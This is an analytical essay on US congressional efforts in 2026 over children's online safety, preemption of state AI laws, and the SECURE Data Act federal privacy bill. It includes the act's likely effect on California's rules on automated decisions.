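On 29 June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act by a large bipartisan majority, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Republicans had first moved the package through committee without Democratic support. The later compromise won Democratic votes but left out the duty of care that the Senate wanted, which Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) had identified on the morning of the vote as the main difference between the chambers.

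The Senate Commerce Committee responded with its own bills. On 5 August it approved KOSA and three other proposals, which together covered addictive design and AI chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The committee acted on KOSA separately from AI preemption, which made the trade harder because KOSA's supporters now had another route to the Senate floor and the House and Senate were further from a common text.

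The chambers had already failed to coordinate on COPPA 2.0, a children's privacy bill. The Senate passed its own version while the House committee was meeting to consider it, and the surprised committee pulled the bill from its agenda. Time was also short. On 21 July, Duball counted only 33 days left in the year when both chambers planned to work.

Meanwhile Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were discussing a different trade, in which Congress would preempt state AI laws and regulate the most advanced AI models itself. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the draft would override state AI laws, put a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. This trade has a simpler logic than Blackburn's, because the federal rules would cover the same subject as the state laws they replaced.

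This bill also ran into trouble. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described it as the most likely route to legislation that year but reported that Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had publicly raised concerns. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz told them that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

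The fourth claim therefore fails for 2026. Each chamber had a majority for a bill called KOSA, but they disagreed on the central duty it should impose, and neither had agreed on how much state AI law to preempt.

### The lame duck and the midterms

The defence bill was again the most likely way to pass legislation before the end of the year, and this time senators used it for children's safety. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, had written a bill to let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that by mid-November their bill was in the manager's amendment, a collection of changes to the Senate's defence bill. The article does not mention KOSA or AI preemption. Neither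 chamber had voted on Blackburn's package by early December.

The Hawley-Durbin bill is narrower than KOSA, and the House still had to agree to it. But its progress shows that a children's safety measure can be added to a must-pass bill without preemption, which makes it harder to persuade KOSA's supporters that they need to accept preemption to get their bill passed.

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Republicans will need 16 Democratic senators, instead of seven, to reach 60 votes for preemption. They will also lose control of the committees and the floor schedule. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, concluded that the result closes the Republican path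 to preemption for at least two years.

That does not rule out a version that Democrats help to write. Klobuchar and Trahan have taken part in talks on bills that would preempt some state laws. Trahan now plans legislation to require independent testing of leading AI models and to clarify when companies are liable for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Democrats will need votes from at least four Republican senators to pass most bills. Trump can veto those bills, so he could demand preemption in exchange for his signature.

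The president would have less leverage over KOSA. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of both chambers, and KOSA's 91 Senate votes far exceeded that threshold. Democrats would still need many Republicans in the House, where the duty of care has been the sticking point, so White House support could help them there.

The elections also gave Democrats full control of six more state governments and the attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Lau and colleagues expect that states may act on technology faster than Congress. If states passed more AI laws, companies would have a stronger reason to seek preemption, and Democrats would give up more state laws by agreeing to it.

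## Joining AI preemption to a federal privacy law

When Blackburn abandoned the 2025 moratorium, she wanted Congress to pass a federal privacy law and KOSA before blocking state AI laws. For the states, accepting preemption in exchange for a privacy law is riskier than accepting it for a children's safety law, because a federal privacy act can override state AI rules without mentioning AI.

### AI rules inside privacy laws

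Software that decides who gets a loan or an apartment uses personal data, so many state legislators regulate it through privacy laws. Most of these laws let people opt out of profiling when it leads to an important decision about them. Profiling is the automated analysis of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

If a federal privacy act sets a ceiling, it can preempt those rules along with the state's rules on advertising and data sales. AI laws outside the privacy codes are at risk too. Fitzgerald (2026), *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*, lists state laws that the privacy group EPIC believes the SECURE Data Act would preempt, including Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That law is not a privacy statute, but the federal bill has provisions on profiling and discriminatory uses of data, and a company could argue that Colorado's law relates to them.

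### How APRA failed

Congress has come close to passing a bipartisan privacy law once. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. Democrats accepted preemption of state privacy laws in exchange for strict limits on data collection, civil rights protections and a limited private right of action, which would have let individuals, and not only the government, sue violators. Both votes against came from California Democrats. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, declined to bring the bill to the floor because it would have weakened her state's privacy law.

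In April 2024, Cantwell, who had found the 2022 bill's enforcement too weak, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who then chaired the House committee. It would have displaced state laws "covered by" its provisions, with exceptions for laws on civil rights, employee privacy and general consumer protection, among others. Individuals could have sued for actual losses and for court orders to stop violations. The bill would also have banned discriminatory uses of personal data, required large companies to assess their algorithms for harm, and let people opt out of algorithmic decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and credit.

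The draft had critics on both sides from the start. The US Chamber of Commerce thought the draft's "covered by" wording preempted too little, while California's privacy regulator wanted a federal floor that states could exceed. Cruz objected to the private right of action.

In June the sponsors removed the bill's sections on civil rights and algorithms, which mattered to Democrats, hoping to satisfy House Republican leaders. Civil rights groups, including the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, turned against the bill. The Republican leaders still opposed it, partly because individuals could still sue, and on 27 June the committee cancelled its vote minutes before it was due to meet.

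### The Republican working group

Guthrie took over the committee in January 2025 and the next month set up a privacy working group of nine Republicans and no Democrats, led by John Joyce of Pennsylvania. Guthrie and Joyce later said they had created it to "reset the discussion", according to *Fedorchak, Colleagues Unveil National Data Privacy Legislative Framework*, from Rep. Fedorchak's office.

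The group began with a public request for information. In it, the group asked, among other things, how a federal privacy law should account for state AI frameworks, including rules on automated decisions, so its members knew early on that privacy law and AI regulation overlapped. Joyce said the group reviewed more than 250 responses.

The group changed course from APRA in three main ways. Joyce told a hearing on 3 June 2026 that its task had been to find a bill that committee Republicans could agree on, which had been hard in the previous Congress. The group also modelled its text on existing state laws. Finally, it dropped the private right of action. IAPP's *SECURE Data Act* reports that the drafters defended this choice by noting that those state laws don't have one either.

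These changes addressed the Republican objections to APRA, but they also removed much of what had persuaded Democrats to accept preemption in 2022. A privacy bill needs Democratic votes in the Senate as much as an AI bill does.

### What the SECURE Data Act would do

Joyce introduced the SECURE Data Act on 21 April 2026 with eight Republican cosponsors, including Obernolte. The bill would let people see, correct, delete and download the personal data a company holds on them, and opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

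Companies would need consent to process sensitive data such as health information or precise location, and a parent's consent to process any data about a child under sixteen. Data brokers, which sell information about people who are not their customers, would have to join a federal register. The act would mainly cover companies with more than $25 million in annual revenue that handle the data of at least 200,000 people a year.

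Under the preemption clause, no state may "prescribe, maintain, or enforce" any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", according to *The SECURE Data Act*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss. This is the broad wording that the Chamber favours. *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, found that the clause could displace general state privacy laws, Illinois's law on biometric data, Washington's law on health data, and state laws on children's privacy. But companies would have to challenge these laws in court one at a time to displace them.

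The SECURE Data Act's effect on state children's laws also matters for the trade over KOSA. The Senate's KOSA would leave stricter state laws in place, but if Congress also passed the SECURE Data Act, companies could use it to challenge some of those laws.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general would enforce the act. They would have to notify a company and give it 45 days to fix the problem before taking it to court. The California Privacy Protection Agency, the only state agency devoted to privacy enforcement, would have no role.

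### The hearing and the link to AI preemption

The hearing split along party lines (transcript in Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*). Republicans praised the bill as a national standard built from laws that both parties had passed in the states. Guthrie cited Kentucky, where a Republican legislature passed a similar law unanimously and a Democratic governor signed it. Democrats said that Republicans had shut them out of the drafting and that many Americans would lose existing protections.

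Several Democrats connected the bill to AI preemption. Yvette Clarke of New York cited Republican efforts to override state AI laws as a reason not to trust the privacy proposal, and Kathy Castor of Florida brought up the committee's vote for the 2025 moratorium.

The sponsors did not formally link AI preemption to the privacy bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearing notice, *Chairmen Guthrie and Bilirakis Announce Hearing* (2026), listed only the SECURE Data Act. The day after the hearing, Obernolte separately released his AI draft with Trahan, who had criticised the privacy bill at the hearing. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, said her group leaves it to Congress whether to pass AI and privacy rules together or separately.

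Together, though, the two bills would preempt more state law than either would alone. Obernolte's AI draft would leave states free to regulate how companies use AI, but the privacy act would take away part of that power, because many uses of AI involve decisions based on personal data. If state legislators accept the AI draft because it spares their rules on AI use, the privacy act could still preempt some of those rules.

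Neither has become law. LegiScan's legislative record *US HB8413* (2026) shows no formal action on the privacy bill between its referral to committee in April and the end of August. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP called the chance of a comprehensive privacy law passing that year "vanishingly small" and said no bipartisan privacy bill had meaningful momentum (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*). No committee vote on the privacy bill had been reported by early December, and the bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January.

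### Whether federal law should be a floor

Some of the arguments against the SECURE Data Act would apply even to a much stronger bill. The broadest is that federal privacy law should always set a minimum that states can exceed. The California Privacy Protection Agency opposed the AI moratorium in 2025 as a threat to existing privacy rights. It opposed the privacy bill on the same grounds in *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026), a letter of 27 April that asked Congress for "a floor, not a ceiling".

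On 2 June the agency joined 16 attorneys general and Hawaii's consumer affairs department in a second letter. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026), the coalition argued that any federal framework must leave states room to respond to new technology. The attorneys general of Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee signed the November 2025 letter against AI preemption but not the June one. Republican state officials may therefore be more open to a privacy package than to AI preemption alone, though not signing a letter is weak evidence of support.

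EPIC also supports a floor. Fitzgerald, its deputy director, named eight federal privacy statutes that let states go further and said that no wave of state laws had followed. She overstated the case when she called a federal ceiling "an aberration" in this field. One of her examples, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, bars states from regulating several of the subjects it covers, and the federal spam law displaces most state rules on commercial email.

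Business witnesses replied that a federal floor would leave the patchwork of state laws in place. Goodloe counted 22 state privacy laws and at least 30 amendments to them, and said companies face "50 moving goalposts". Fitzgerald answered that companies complying with a high enough floor would also satisfy most state laws. That would simplify compliance until a state adopted a stricter rule. Supporters of a floor want states to have that option, so the two sides disagree about the purpose of a national law as well as its wording.

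### Whether this bill is too weak

A person can accept a federal limit on how strict state privacy laws can be and still think the SECURE Data Act sets that limit too low. The main dispute is over data minimisation, the principle that companies should collect only the data they need. Under the Act, a company must limit collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed. Maryland limits collection to what is necessary to provide the product the customer requested, a test it borrowed from the 2022 federal bill.

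Under Maryland's test, for example, a flashlight app could not collect a user's location, because a flashlight doesn't need it. Under the federal bill, the company could disclose that it collects location data for marketing and then ask for consent. Fitzgerald argued that consent gives little protection when refusing means not using the service. She gave the example of an app that her son's football league requires parents to download.

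The bill also leaves out tools that many states have adopted. Twelve states make companies honour a browser setting that opts a user out of data sales on every site, while the federal bill would only order a study of the idea. Nineteen of the 22 state laws require companies to assess the risks of some kinds of data processing, but the bill does not. The California Privacy Protection Agency stressed that Californians could lose a tool that sends one deletion request to every registered data broker. More than 300,000 of them had signed up for it within five months.

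Tyler Bridegan, who led privacy enforcement for the Texas attorney general until the end of 2025, defended the bill's reliance on consent. He said a company must prove that consent was specific and informed, and that a checkbox at the end of a long policy would not be enough. He noted that Texas had more than once recovered over $1 billion under laws based on consent. He added that California doesn't require consent for sensitive data, so the federal bill is stricter than California's law on this point. Fitzgerald objected that the bill lacks the wording many states use to rule out consent obtained through broad terms of service or manipulative design. If she is right, courts might not read the federal clause as strictly as Bridegan expects.

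They also disagreed about the 45-day period for fixing violations. Fitzgerald said a company could secretly sell people's location data and escape any penalty by stopping in time. Bridegan thought such a company could not use the period, because it could not undo the sale. In his experience, these clauses mostly cover technical faults, such as missing language in a privacy policy. His reading is plausible, but the bill would make regulators offer the period in every case, so companies would have a reason to argue in court that stopping counts as a fix.

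The witnesses also disagreed about who should enforce the law. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small businesses elsewhere pay $10,000 or $15,000 to settle weak privacy lawsuits because fighting them costs more. Fitzgerald suggested limiting private suits to larger companies, which would address much of that concern. Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, worried that relying on attorneys general would make enforcement vary from state to state, as the laws do now.

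Both sides overstated their case when comparing the bill with state law. Fitzgerald called it weaker than the weakest state law, but FPF found that it includes data minimisation, which Iowa's and Utah's laws lack. Obernolte said the drafters had aimed for the middle, but FPF found the bill closest to the narrower state laws, such as those of Kentucky, Tennessee and Utah. Joyce pointed out that Consumer Reports, a consumer group, had praised Connecticut's similar law in 2022. Connecticut's attorney general has since called that law's data minimisation rule an "exploitable standard".

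EPIC's most serious charge is that passing the bill would be "worse than no federal privacy law at all". Obernolte asked how that could be true when more than half the states have no general privacy law. Fitzgerald replied that most companies already offer the basic rights nationwide. But a company can withdraw a right it grants voluntarily, and no regulator can enforce it. People in Mississippi, which has no general privacy law, would probably gain from the bill, while people in Maryland would probably lose. EPIC's judgement depends on giving more weight to the losses, and to the stricter laws that states could no longer pass, than to the gains.

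### Whether any trade is acceptable

Most of the bill's opponents in Washington are open to some trades. EPIC disliked the preemption clauses in the 2022 bill and APRA but supported both bills because it thought their rules were mostly stronger than state law. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, told the hearing that a compromise like those bills was still the only way forward. Soto was willing to accept preemption if people could get court orders against companies and recover their lawyers' fees.

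State officials are harder to satisfy. Even a very strict federal ceiling would deny the coalition the room to legislate that it demands, and California's agency opposed the 2022 and 2024 bills as well. But Tom Kemp, the agency's director, called a strong federal law "worth pursuing", so he objects to giving up state power, not to federal rules as such. Congress doesn't need the agency's consent, but the agency's objections influence California's large House delegation, as they did in 2022.

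### California's rules on automated decisions

California's rules on automated decision-making technology show how much it matters which law AI preemption is packaged with. The state's privacy agency completed the rules in 2025 under the California Consumer Privacy Act, and companies must comply from January 2027. They apply when a business uses software to fully or substantially replace human judgement in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care.

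Suppose a large property company's software rejects a would-be tenant and no employee reviews the decision. Under California's rules, the company must tell her beforehand that it uses the software, and it must let her opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a person who can overturn the result. If she asks, it must explain how the software reached its decision. It must also assess the risks of using the software.

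The May 2025 moratorium would have stopped California from enforcing almost all of these rules for ten years because, like the state's chatbot law, they fit none of the House's exemptions. The tenant would have kept her other privacy rights, such as the right to have her data deleted, but no federal rule on automated decisions would have replaced California's.

The April and June 2024 drafts of APRA would have affected state AI rules differently. The April draft gave people notice and an opt-out when an algorithm made or helped make a decision about housing, so a court would probably have found California's similar rules "covered by" the act and therefore preempted. Californians would have lost the state rule and gained a federal one that was broader in one respect, because it also applied when the software only assisted a human. After the sponsors deleted the algorithm sections in June,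 APRA no longer covered the subject, and California's rules would have had a good chance of surviving. APRA lost the support of civil rights groups because of this deletion, even though it would have protected more state AI rules.

The SECURE Data Act would probably preempt California's rules for this tenant, because the act has its own opt-out from profiling and a state rule on automated housing decisions clearly relates to it. She could still opt out under the federal right, which FPF reads as applying to decisions made solely by machine, like this one. But she would lose the right to an explanation, and the company would no longer have to assess the risks.

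The result is less certain if she is applying for a job. K&L Gates' *Is America Finally Getting a National Data Privacy Law* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the bill covers decisions to deny someone an employment opportunity. But FPF points out that the bill exempts data about employees and job applicants, which could make the hiring part of California's law harder to preempt. An employer would argue that California's hiring rule relates to the federal opt-out, and California would answer that Congress had left applicants out of the act. If the employer won and the exemption also kept the applicant from using the federal opt-out, she would have neither protection.
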